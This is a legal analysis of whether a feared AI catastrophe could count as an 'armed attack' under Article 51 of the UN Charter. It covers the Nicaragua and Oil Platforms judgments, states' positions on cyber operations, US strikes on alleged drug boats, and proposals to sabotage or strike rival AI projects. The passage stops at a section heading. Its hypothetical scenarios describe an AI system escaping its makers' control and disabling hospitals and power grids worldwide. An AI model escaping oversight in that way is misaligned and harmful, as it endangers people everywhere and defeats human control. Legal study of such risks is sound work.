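# Whether a Feared AI Catastrophe Can Count as an Armed Attack under Article 51

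## The rules on force and the claim to be tested

Article 51 of the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation and binds almost every state, preserves a state's right to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Governments usually invoke it after events such as an invasion or a bombing. Since at least 2023, some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and advocates have argued that states may also have to use force against the danger that an AI system will escape its makers' control and kill people in every country, without anyone having intended it. One group has written Article 51 into a draft treaty for that purpose. A state that bombs a foreign data centre to stop such a catastrophe may be acting in self-defence if the catastrophe counts as an armed attack. Otherwise, the bombing is very probably unlawful, unless it has some other legal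 basis.

### The Charter's rules

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. A missile strike on a data centre in another state is a use of force even if a private company owns the building, and even if the attacking government has good reasons. Those reasons matter only if they bring the strike within one of the exceptions to the ban.

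The Center for International Policy, in *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, lists two exceptions to the ban on force, authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack. It concludes that neither covered the United States' 2026 strikes on Iran. Lawyers often add consent as a third exception, since a state that invites foreign forces onto its territory cannot object to their entry.

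The Security Council has fifteen member states, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto its decisions. Under Article 39 the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If it finds one, it can impose sanctions, and under Article 42 it can take military action by air, sea or land if it considers that sanctions would be inadequate or have failed. The Council can use these powers in response to a threat to the peace, without finding that an attack has occurred.

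A state can act in self-defence without the Security Council's permission, so a state that wants to act quickly will rely on that right. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence", on the condition that an armed attack "occurs" against a member state. "Collective" means that one state may use force to defend another. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace, and a state that exercises it must report to the Council immediately. The Charter does not define "armed attack". Most lawyers read the phrase as narrower than "force" in Article 2(4), so a state can suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force. They disagree more sharply about "occurs", which, read literally, rules out any response to an attack that has not begun.

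Customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice because they accept them as law, applies alongside the treaty. The word "inherent" in Article 51 points to a right that existed in custom before 1945, and custom still supplies part of its content. Custom, not the Article's text, requires that defensive force be necessary to deal with the attack and proportionate to that purpose. Custom can also change. When one state bombs another's reactor or computing facility, the justification it gives and the protests or silence of other governments become evidence of what the law is. Anyone who cites earlier strikes as precedent for using force against AI projects therefore has to show that other states accepted those strikes as lawful.

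### The International Court of Justice and the Nicaragua case

The International Court of Justice, in The Hague, is the United Nations' principal court. Its fifteen judges decide disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction and give advisory opinions when United Nations bodies ask for them. A company or a scientist cannot be a party. A judgment binds only the states in the case, but governments and scholars treat the Court's reasoning as the leading guide to the law. On the meaning of armed attack, they go first to *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986).

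The dispute began with the fall of President Anastasio Somoza's government in July 1979. The Sandinistas, who had led the armed opposition, installed a new government, which at first received economic aid from the United States. Washington suspended that aid in January 1981 and ended it in April, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to supply guerrillas in El Salvador, including with arms. Meanwhile Nicaraguans opposed to the new government, many of them former members of Somoza's National Guard, had formed armed bands known as the contras. One of the two main groups operated along the Honduran border and the other along the Costa Rican border. In 1983 the US Congress voted money for intelligence agencies to support, "directly or indirectly", military or paramilitary operations in Nicaragua. Nicaragua also complained of the mining of its ports in early 1984 and of attacks on ports, oil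 installations and a naval base, which it attributed to people paid and commanded by the United States.

Nicaragua sued the United States on 9 April 1984. The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction, lost in November, and announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part. The Court continued without it, as its Statute allows. The American justification, as far as the judges had it before them, was collective self-defence. The United States claimed to be aiding El Salvador, which it said Nicaragua had attacked by arming the guerrillas.

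The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation that excluded certain disputes arising under multilateral treaties, and the Charter is a multilateral treaty. The judges therefore decided the self-defence question under customary law. This made the judgment more useful than it might have been, because they had to say what custom required. They rejected the American justification by twelve votes to three.

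Four rulings by the International Court of Justice in Nicaragua v. United States come up in almost every later argument about Article 51. The court held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, distinguished from lesser uses by their scale and effects, and that supplying arms to rebels falls short. It held that the contras' conduct would count as the United States' own only if the United States had effective control of the operations in which it occurred; providing money, training and weapons was not enough. It also held that a state that wants others to defend it must declare that it has been attacked and request their help. Finally, it held that a state's failure to report to the Security Council can be evidence that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

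The case concerned only people who meant to fight, so the judges had no reason to ask whether an accident could be an armed attack or whether a machine could be an attacker. An adviser who applies their tests to an AI system is therefore extending them.

### Two proposals to use force against AI projects

*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (March 2026), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, examined Iranian attacks on data centres during the war with the United States and Israel and judged them likely war crimes. That judgment rests on the law governing how a war is fought, which applies to both sides regardless of who started it. Article 51 belongs to a separate body of law, which governs when a state may resort to force at all. Scholars have started to examine how AI affects that law too. *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), published by International Law Studies,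 includes articles by Katie A. Johnston on the armed attack threshold and Russell Buchan on intention and causation.

The better-known of the two proposals is "Superintelligence Strategy", which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The three authors expect that any major power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival use such a system to gain unanswerable military superiority. The sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks and extend, if necessary, to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, on the model of nuclear deterrence, and recommend that states make it more stable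 by agreeing on warnings, escalation steps and inspection.

Much sabotage of a rival's AI would never raise a question under Article 51. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which summarises their 2024 book chapter, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, who teach law at American universities, argue that corrupting the data on which a rival trains its AI is unlikely to be a use of force, and that the same is true of the vast majority of cyber operations. Many call even Stuxnet, the code that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, a use of force, but no state has formally described it as one. Cyber operations that fall short of force may still break the rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs. A physical strike, however, needs self-defence to justify it.

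"Superintelligence Strategy" does not use Article 51 to justify that strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) came closest to doing so six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They wrote that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that critics who called the threat of sabotage coercive had mistaken self-defence for aggression. But "act of war" is not a Charter term, and they do not cite the Charter. Their account of MAIM makes an argument from the Charter harder, because they say states disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat, "not in response to an attack". They also do not separate two dangers that the law may treat differently: a rival government gaining and using a decisive weapon, and that government losing control of its system, which they say would alarm even its allies.

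Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that mutual sabotage lacks the clear red lines of nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI development is gradual and no particular step calls for a response. They add that governments now regard training an AI system as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centres as "beyond the pale". Their point about deterrence also matters legally, because customary law depends on what states accept. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but answer that norms will adapt as officials grasp the danger. Norms may adapt, but an adviser who has to give an opinion before they do cannot rely on it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have set out strategies that depend less on threats of sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting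 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also build on resilience.

The other proposal does name Article 51. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could end in human extinction. The draft would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, that bans large training runs and tracks the specialised chips they need. MIRI was still proposing the plan in May 2026, in its *Summary* (2026). A version of the treaty also appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the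 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, and the site's *Article XII* contains the same sentence on Article 51.

Article XII, "Protective Actions", would allow a party to act on credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is conducting or "imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the treaty's main rules. The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military action to destroy AI hardware. Except in emergencies, Scher and colleagues would require a state to try other means first, such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The state would also have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it could not annex territory or seek to change a regime. The treaty's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would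 review each action afterwards.

The legal basis takes up a few lines, in which the parties recognise that superintelligence anywhere would threaten all of them, that states have a right to self-defence under Article 51 and "longstanding precedent", and that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action. The passage invokes Article 51 without arguing that it applies or identifying the armed attack or the attacker. Article XII also attaches the word "imminently" to a forbidden activity, whereas lawyers who accept self-defence against imminent attacks apply the test to the attack itself. One such activity is a training run of more than 10^24 computing operations, and by the drafters' own figures DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that. To trigger Article XII, the run would also have to be aimed at superintelligence, but it would still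 be a computation rather than an act of violence.

The precedents do not settle the legal question either. Scher and colleagues list the Security Council's sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The sanctions were the Council's own measures, so they do not show what a state may do alone. The other examples show that powerful states take such action, but whether the law allowed it is the point in dispute.

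Under the draft, the parties agree in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or as grounds for using force in return, which resembles consent. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it, and under Article 103 of the Charter a member's Charter obligations prevail over its other agreements. Force against an outsider, the case the drafters most need to cover, must be justified by Article 51 alone.

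The main legal objection was published before the draft. Corn and Jensen concluded that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, and that this rules out force in self-defence. They were considering ordinary strategic competition, not an AI system out of control, so their conclusion applies more to building AI than to a disaster in progress. A commenter on a forum copy of Yudkowsky's 2023 article for TIME magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, had made the point more bluntly about an earlier proposal. The commenter knew of no treaty that allows force against an outsider that has not attacked first, and added that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was no precedent because it was unlawful, though Israel had been right to do it. Many people may come to see force against AI the same way, as unlawful but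 right.

### One scenario in three versions

The arguments are easier to judge against fixed facts, so this report uses two hypothetical states. State H is the host state, where the AI system is built or first runs. State V wants to use force to stop the system.

In version 1, a company in State H is training a new system. State V's scientists put the chance that it will escape control and kill people everywhere within a year at 10%. Nothing has happened yet. The number is similar to some expert estimates of the risk from AI in general. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. State V's estimate is a far stronger claim and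 needs far stronger evidence, because it concerns one system and one year rather than AI in general over no fixed period.

In version 2, the system has escaped and runs on servers in several states. Without orders from anyone, it is already disabling hospitals and power grids around the world, including in State H, where it began.

In version 3, State H's military released the system against State V's networks, and it spread further than intended. A government ordered the release against a chosen target, and only the extent of the damage was accidental. Of the three versions, this is by far the closest to the facts the Court considered in 1986, but the two proposals call for action at the stage of version 1.

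### The tests in order

An adviser to State V would have to put these questions to each version.

1. Is the harm "armed", and is it grave enough? Code that shuts down a hospital destroys no building, though patients may die of it.
2. Does an attack have to be intended, and if so, must the attacker have intended all the harm or only some of it?
3. Is State H the attacker? This depends on attribution, the rules that decide whose conduct counts as a state's own. A company is not its government, while an army is.
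4. If State H is not the attacker, can a company be one, or the AI system itself? *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) mentions AI as a possible non-state actor and sets the question aside as too complex.
5. May State V use force on State H's territory when State H has attacked nobody? Some states and scholars would allow it if the host is unwilling or unable to deal with the attacker, a reading that Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, calls controversial.
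6. Which state is the victim, when the danger is to all of them?
7. If the attack has not yet come, is it close enough, and has State V proved it well enough?

The claim is defeated if it fails at any of these points except the question about State H's own role. If the answer to that question is no, the adviser then looks for another attacker. If the claim succeeds, State V may use only necessary and proportionate force, and it must report what it does to the Security Council. If the claim fails, State V has two other options that do not depend on finding an attacker. It can plead necessity, which under the law of state responsibility can excuse breaking a rule to avert a grave and imminent peril, or it can ask the Council to act.

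## Deciding whether the harm is armed and grave enough

State V's adviser first has to ask whether the harm is grave enough and whether it is armed. Gravity is easier to explain, because the International Court of Justice gave a measure for it in the Nicaragua judgment, while no court has given one for "armed".

### How grave the force must be

In paragraph 191, the Court distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force" from lesser forms. It took its examples of lesser force from a General Assembly declaration that includes rules against carrying out armed reprisals and encouraging armed bands to raid neighbouring states.

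In paragraph 195, the Court held that a state commits an armed attack by sending armed bands across a border if the operation, "because of its scale and effects", would have counted as one had regular troops carried it out. Otherwise it may be "a mere frontier incident". A border patrol that fires a few shots and withdraws is presumably a frontier incident, but the Court did not say how much graver an operation must be to count as an armed attack.

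Cyber operations have made governments reconsider the question, and *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) collects their published positions. (The *jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may resort to force.) The 55 members of the African Union explain the two terms most fully. For them, scale covers how long an attack lasts, what and where its targets are, and which weapons the attacker uses, while effects are the extent of the damage. That still leaves room for judgment, and the late Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, whom Schmitt and Pakkam quote, thought it left a great deal. France, Singapore and NATO also accept that a series of smaller cyberattacks may together amount to an armed attack, though France and Singapore require the attacks to come from one source or from several acting in concert.

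The United States rejects the distinction between grave and lesser force. It holds that a state may act in self-defence against any illegal use of force, provided that the response is necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that had publicly taken this view of cyber operations, and they call the American position an outlier. On the majority view, a state that suffers lesser force is limited to other means, such as countermeasures. If State V adopted the American view, it would still need to show that there was force, but not that the force was grave.

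### Whether there must be a weapon

The Court held in paragraph 39 of its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's rules apply to "any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". An army that spread plague in a neighbouring country would not fall outside Article 51 merely because it used bacteria instead of explosives. But the holding presupposes a use of force and does not help to decide what counts as one.

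Lawyers traditionally understood force as physical coercion by military means. When a wave of cyber operations hit Estonia in 2007, government legal advisers could not readily say whether code could be force. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study sponsored by a NATO-accredited centre on how international law applies to cyber operations, records its experts' unanimous view that it could, based partly on paragraph 39. Governments have since agreed. Germany emphasises effects rather than means, and the Netherlands says much the same. Harold Koh, then legal adviser to the US State Department, said in 2012 that a cyberattack is a use of force if it does the kind of physical damage a bomb or missile would. On this view, an attacker needs no weapon in the ordinary sense but must do something comparable to using one.

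Martynova (2025), in *Article 51 and cyberspace*, describes two alternatives to judging an attack by its effects. The first is based on the instrument used, and treats cyber tools as capable of violating the ban on force like any other. The second is based on the target, so an attack on critical infrastructure could qualify because of what it hits. Martynova warns that the second could expand the concept of armed attack too far, since states do not agree on which infrastructure is critical. This approach would appeal to State V because most people consider hospitals and power grids critical, but it would also cover many minor intrusions that no government regards as an armed attack.

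### What cyber operations would qualify

The published positions divide according to the kind of harm.

| Result of the cyber operation | States that say it can be an armed attack | States that hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or major physical destruction | Australia, France, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, the United States and others | None on record |
| Systems stop working, with no physical damage | France, Ireland, Italy, Norway, Singapore | The Netherlands sees no international consensus |
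| Economic loss only | France | Finland wants further study; Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway say only that it may be a use of force |

Some governments have given examples of cyber operations that could count as armed attacks. New Zealand mentions disabling a nuclear reactor's cooling, with serious damage and loss of life. Norway mentions bringing down an aircraft, and Singapore cites a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure. France excludes limited or reversible disruption. Most states have published nothing on operations that neither kill nor destroy. As Martynova notes, no cyber operation has yet been treated as an armed attack, because none has been intense enough. The published positions are therefore untested predictions about what governments would accept.

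If a hostile state's cyber command disabled State V's hospitals and power grids, as the AI system does in version 2, and many patients died because their ventilators or operating theatres lost power, the operation would almost certainly be an armed attack. Some of those deaths would be indirect, since the code would stop the grid and the loss of power would kill the patients. Australia counts indirect consequences that an attacker could reasonably expect. The United States asks whether the activity "proximately" results in death, and deaths from a hospital power cut should meet that standard too.

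A national blackout lasting weeks would count as an armed attack under Singapore's position, and probably under Ireland's and Italy's, even if nobody could prove it had killed anyone. The Dutch reservation would apply to it. A two-hour blackout, with hospitals running safely on generators, would not count under France's position and probably not under most others. If the same operation only froze State V's banks, State V could confidently cite only France's position. Dinstein doubted that purely financial losses would be enough, though he thought the case clearer if the country's whole economic infrastructure were close to collapse.

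Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó, whose textbook Schmitt and Pakkam cite, propose a narrower rule for operations that cause no immediate physical harm. The operation must stop the state from performing essential functions for a long time, or clearly aim to; it must be hard to reverse; and it must be attributable to a state or an organised armed group. The AI system in version 2 could easily meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third unless the adviser can find a state or such a group behind it. The tests on who caused the harm address that question.

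Version 3 raises little difficulty at this stage. State H's military released the system against State V's networks, so there was an operation, and the adviser only has to assess how much damage it did. In version 1 there is no damage to assess. The forecast harm, that the system may kill everyone, is as grave as possible, but training the system is not a use of force, even on the American view.

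### Whether mass death is enough by itself

An advocate for State V might try to skip these distinctions by pointing out that governments say they look at effects rather than means. If crashing one airliner can be an armed attack, the advocate would argue, an event that kills a million people must be one too, whatever caused it. The cyber materials give this argument some support. The Tallinn experts listed more than a dozen factors for deciding whether a cyber operation is a use of force, including severity, directness, speed and military character. They thought only severity could settle the matter alone. Many governments now also use scale and effects to decide whether a cyber operation is force at all, not just whether the force is grave. The advocate can argue that effects already define force, so the number of dead should be decisive.

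Scale and effects are properties of an operation. In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice used them to distinguish grave uses of force from lesser ones. In the cyber positions, they help to decide whether one party's act against another resembles a use of force. An earthquake may have a larger scale and worse effects than an invasion, but no state has a right of self-defence against it because it is not an operation. Severity alone can settle the matter only after a lawyer has identified the operation it belongs to.

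The advocate may reply that this is formalism, and that a rule meant to protect states should protect them from what is most likely to destroy them. That argument has force as a reason to change the law. It has also been tested unusually directly as an account of the present law since September 2025, when the United States cited a very large number of deaths to justify military strikes.

### The strikes on alleged drug boats

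On 2 September 2025, US forces struck a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed eleven people who, according to President Donald Trump, were members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua carrying drugs to the United States. By 4 December 2025, there had been 22 strikes and 87 deaths, according to *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report in the *American Journal of International Law*. By 1 December 2026, the toll had reached at least 249 people and 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026).

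The administration gave more than one legal explanation at home. Trump wrote to Congress on 4 September that the cartels had caused "the deaths of tens of thousands" and that the United States had to meet the threat with force in self-defence. McBrien of the legal website Lawfare reported that the letter relied on the president's constitutional powers in domestic law and on the inherent right of self-defence in international law. In a later notice to Congress, the administration went further, declaring a "non-international armed conflict", meaning a war with an armed group rather than a state, and describing the cartels' trafficking as "an armed attack against the United States". The Justice Department also produced a classified opinion. Sources told The Intercept (2025) that it treats the drugs as lawful military targets because they earn money for the cartels. That theory covers only what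 US forces may hit once a war exists, so it does not explain how the cartels attacked the United States.

On 10 October, the American representative told the Security Council that the actions of two cartels constituted an armed attack and that the United States had to use force "in self-defence and in defence of others", according to the United Nations' *Venezuela Calls Caribbean Vessel Attacks ‘Extrajudicial Killings’*, an unofficial summary of the meeting. The administration called the trafficking, not the deaths, an armed attack, but the deaths were its main evidence that the trafficking was grave enough to count as one.

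Few other governments accepted this in public, and several objected. Venezuela told the Council that the strikes were "extrajudicial killings" and not self-defence. Sierra Leone warned the Council that force would have no legal foundation unless the Council authorised it or it responded to an armed attack. Russia accused Washington of shooting first, without trial or investigation, and China said that the operations threatened the right to life and freedom of navigation. France's foreign minister said in November that the operations violated international law. The Netherlands, Britain and Colombia restricted intelligence sharing.

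These protests are weaker evidence about the meaning of "armed attack" than one might expect from their number. Most critics relied on human rights, the lack of proof or international law in general, and only Sierra Leone came close to stating the Article 51 test. Britain's representative spent much of the October meeting criticising Venezuela's government. CounterVortex's *UN experts demand end to US strikes on 'drug boats'* reports a more specific objection from a group of UN human rights experts, who found that the cartels were not carrying out armed attacks and that the United States therefore had no right of self-defence against them.

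Legal scholars have addressed the test more directly. Within days of the first strike, Schmitt published *Striking Drug Cartels Under the Jus ad Bellum* in Just Security. He accepts that the drug trade leads to illness and death, but finds the chain of causes too long. Others distribute and sell the drugs after the cartel has shipped them, users choose to buy them, and in most cases nobody dies. He concludes that a shipment is not a use of force and so cannot be an armed attack on either the American or the majority view. He thinks the more generous positions on cyber operations do not help the United States, because few states hold them and because a cyber operation does its harm directly and usually fast. He also concludes that the United States could not add together shipments by cartels that do not cooperate and respond to a general "drug crisis".

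The case report in the *American Journal of International Law* and a law review post by Fernandez (2026) also conclude that the cartels committed no armed attack. Chatham House's *Attacks on ‘drug boats’ are pushing the US away from the consensus* (2025) contrasts Trump's figure of tens of thousands of dead with Article 51's requirement of an armed attack. Waxman, in *Armed Conflict?*, accepts that the White House may have reason to see trafficking as a grave threat, but says it has not made a persuasive case that the cartels are waging war. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told CNN that the administration's reasoning would let it call trafficking by any group, however small, an attack and respond with lethal force.

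The boat strikes are an imperfect parallel for State V. They took place at sea, and as Schmitt notes in Just Security, the Charter's ban on force protects states, not independent gangs, so a strike on a stateless boat may not need Article 51. State V would need Article 51 to justify striking a data centre in State H, so it would depend more heavily on an argument that has so far persuaded very few people outside the US government.

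### Pollution, disease and AI accidents

If tens of thousands of drug deaths do not make trafficking an armed attack, the same number of deaths from smoke drifting across a border cannot make running a power station an armed attack. The state that allows the smoke may be breaking other rules and may owe compensation. Disease is the clearest example. State H uses force if its army releases a virus in State V's capital, even though the weapon is a virus. But if the same virus escapes from a badly run laboratory in State H and kills as many people, the death toll alone does not make the leak an armed attack.

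AI accidents are more varied. Suppose a company in State H sells hospitals a program for calculating drug doses, and a fault in it kills thousands of patients in State V. This resembles a defective medicine, and nobody would call it force. The system in version 2 is a harder case, and here the comparison with drug trafficking helps State V. The system enters the networks of hospitals and grid operators and shuts them down, as a hostile cyber unit would, and the harm follows within minutes, with no dealer or buyer in between. Schmitt's objection about causation defeats the American claim against the cartels, but not State V's.

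In version 2, nobody is conducting an operation. The states that published cyber positions were thinking of governments and hackers, and they did not say whether code that acts on nobody's orders can use force. An adviser can fairly tell State V that the harm is grave enough and takes the form states associate with a cyber armed attack. Whether it is an armed attack depends on intention and on who, if anyone, is the attacker.

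### How to spot the error in a legal text

The common error is to infer an armed attack from the number of deaths. This is easy to miss because legal texts seldom state the inference. They give a casualty figure, then invoke self-defence in the next sentence.

A reader can check whether an argument identifies an armed attack by finding the words "armed attack" or "self-defence" and asking what act they refer to. The next step is to cross out the casualty figures. If the remaining text still describes someone using force, the figures show the gravity of that force. If it describes only a dangerous product, a failure of regulation or a risk, the argument has used the figures in place of an attack. Another check is to replace the cause with an epidemic that kills the same number of people. An argument that works equally well for influenza is flawed, because it would count a disease outbreak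 as an armed attack.

Trump's letter of 4 September fails this test. Without the deaths, the passage on self-defence describes violent criminal groups that operate across the hemisphere and states that cannot or will not stop them, but no attack on the United States. France's position on cyber operations also mentions heavy loss of life, but it passes because the deaths result from a state's cyberattack. The Article 51 passage in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty fails at the first step. It refers to the scale and speed of the danger from superintelligence, which sounds like the Court's "scale and effects", but the Court applied that phrase to an operation by armed men.

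## Deciding whether an attack must be intended

In version 2, the AI system does to State V's hospitals what a hostile cyber unit would do, but nobody has ordered it to. State V's adviser therefore has to ask whether an armed attack must be intended. The Charter does not mention intention, and the International Court of Justice has discussed it only briefly.

Intention raises three questions, which lawyers often treat as one: whether anyone meant to harm this particular state, whether anyone meant to use force at all, and whether anyone used force, whatever they meant. A gunner who aims at State B and hits State C meant to use force, but not against State C. If an electrical fault launches a missile that hits State B, nobody meant to use force, but State B may still say that force was used against it. If a badly built dam bursts and floods a town across the border, most lawyers would say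 that nobody used force.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, distinguishes three versions of the intention requirement and contrasts them with objective responsibility, which requires neither intention nor negligence. He is writing about Article 2(4), the ban on force, rather than Article 51, but his categories are the clearest available. The differences between them matter when something goes wrong.

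| Rule | State A hits the wrong building in State B | State A aims at State B but hits State C | State A's missile launches itself and hits State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific intent: State A must mean to hit that target | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Hostile intent: State A must mean to use force against that state | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| General intent: State A must mean to use force against someone | Breach | Breach | No breach |
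| Objective responsibility: State A need only cause the harm | Breach if foreseeable | Breach if foreseeable | Breach if foreseeable |

According to Buchan, most writers on the use of force think Article 2(4) requires intention, and the few who have examined the point closely tend to favour hostile intent. He favours objective responsibility, which is the minority view.

### The Oil Platforms case

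On this point, lawyers most often cite the International Court of Justice's 2003 judgment in *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)*. The case arose from the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, when both sides laid mines in the Persian Gulf and neutral shipping suffered heavily. Some Kuwaiti tankers sailed under the American flag, with US warships as escorts. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of these tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, near a Kuwaiti oil terminal and injured six of the crew. Three days later, US destroyers warned the staff of an Iranian offshore oil complex to leave, then almost completely destroyed one platform and severely damaged another.

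On 14 April 1988 the US warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine that injured ten sailors. Four days later US forces attacked two more Iranian oil complexes, as part of a larger operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. After each round of strikes, the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence under Article 51.

Iran sued the United States in 1992 under their 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce. The treaty allowed each side to take measures "necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The judges interpreted that exception in light of the general law on the use of force. The United States therefore had to show that Iran was responsible for attacks on it, that those attacks were grave enough to be armed attacks, that its response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets.

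The American claim failed first on the evidence. In paragraphs 57 to 61, the Court held that the United States bore the burden of proving an armed attack by Iran. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile, only whether the evidence established that Iran had. US forces had recovered no fragments of the missile, and the judges found the satellite pictures of the supposed launch sites unclear. A Kuwaiti officer had seen a missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later and had seen neither the launch nor the impact. About three months before the missile strike, Iran's president had threatened to attack the United States if it did not leave the region, but the Court held that this did not prove who had fired. It gave little weight to shipping publications that blamed Iran because it did not know what their reports relied on.

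In paragraph 64, the judges assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was responsible for everything the United States complained of, and still found no armed attack. They reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 km away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City*, only programmed to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. One of the mined tankers was American-owned but did not fly the American flag. US forces said they had caught an Iranian ship, the *Iran Ajr*, laying mines, but the Court saw no evidence that the minelaying was "aimed specifically at the United States". The United States also had not established that the mine that struck the tanker *Bridgeton* was laid with "the specific intention of harming that ship" or any other American one. The judges concluded that even taken together, the incidents fell short of a "most grave" use of force.

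The Court dealt with the *Samuel B. Roberts* separately. Mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those of other Iranian mines, which the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". In paragraph 72 it left open whether mining a single military vessel could be enough to trigger the right of self-defence. But "in view of all the circumstances", including the inconclusive evidence against Iran, it held that the United States had not justified its strikes. It also found both rounds of strikes unnecessary, and the second disproportionate. Iran received no compensation, because the Court found that the strikes had not interrupted any trade that the treaty protected.

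### What the Court meant by "specific intention"

State H's lawyers would read paragraph 64 as a general rule. Although the Court assumed that Iran had laid the mines, and American ships had hit some of them, it found no armed attack, partly because nobody had shown that Iran meant to harm American ships. The lawyers would argue that if a mine laid by a navy at war does not qualify as an armed attack without that intention, an AI system that nobody aimed at State V cannot qualify either.

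State V's lawyers would reply that the judges were weighing the facts of one case. The Court's list in paragraph 51 of what the United States had to prove does not include intention. The United States itself raised intention when it told the Security Council that Iran was laying mines "for the purpose of sinking or damaging" American ships, so paragraph 64 may mean only that it had not proved what it alleged. Iran was also at war with Iraq. If a navy lays mines against one enemy and a neutral ship hits one, a court deciding whether the navy has attacked the neutral state would naturally consider the aim of the minelaying.

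Paragraph 72 also helps State V. A moored mine cannot distinguish between ships, yet the Court was willing to consider that one mine hitting one warship might be enough for an armed attack. It did not say that the minelayer must have intended to hit that ship or a ship of that flag. *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*, by Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, sets out the judgment's main points on self-defence without including a rule on intention. It discusses necessity, proportionality, the requirement of a military target, and the Court's refusal to treat a series of incidents as one continuous attack. The omission is weak evidence, but specialists would probably have noticed if the Court had just added a new element to the definition of armed attack.

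The factual reading fits the judgment better, but it does not resolve the problem. State H can still quote the words "specific intention" from the Court's reasoning, and State V can respond only with an interpretation.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), Leys argues that if a state's autonomous weapon uses force without the close involvement of a human commander, the victim may have no right of self-defence under the precedents of the International Court of Justice. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that sending fighters can be an armed attack but supplying weapons cannot, and Leys thinks an autonomous weapon may be treated like supplied weapons rather than fighters. He adds that the Court has repeatedly suggested that naval mines are not armed attacks. This claim is too strong, because his quotation of paragraph 72 of the Oil Platforms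 judgment omits the words about the inconclusive evidence against Iran, which were a large part of the reason the American claim failed. Leys accepts that a court might look at the damage instead, and he thinks it would be absurd to deny that there was an armed attack where a soldier ordered the machine to fire.

Erin Pobjie notes in *Prohibited Force* (2024), in the chapter *Elements of 'Use of Force'*, that some writers require intention for an armed attack. Others dispute this, she notes, because hostile intent may be better considered when asking whether force in self-defence is necessary. If a shell strays over a border during an exercise and the gunners stop at once, the victim has no need to shoot back, whether or not the shell counts as an armed attack. On this approach, intention is mainly evidence of whether more harm is coming. That would help State V in version 2, where the harm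 continues although nobody intends it. But the necessity of a response matters only if there has been an armed attack.

### The case for requiring intention

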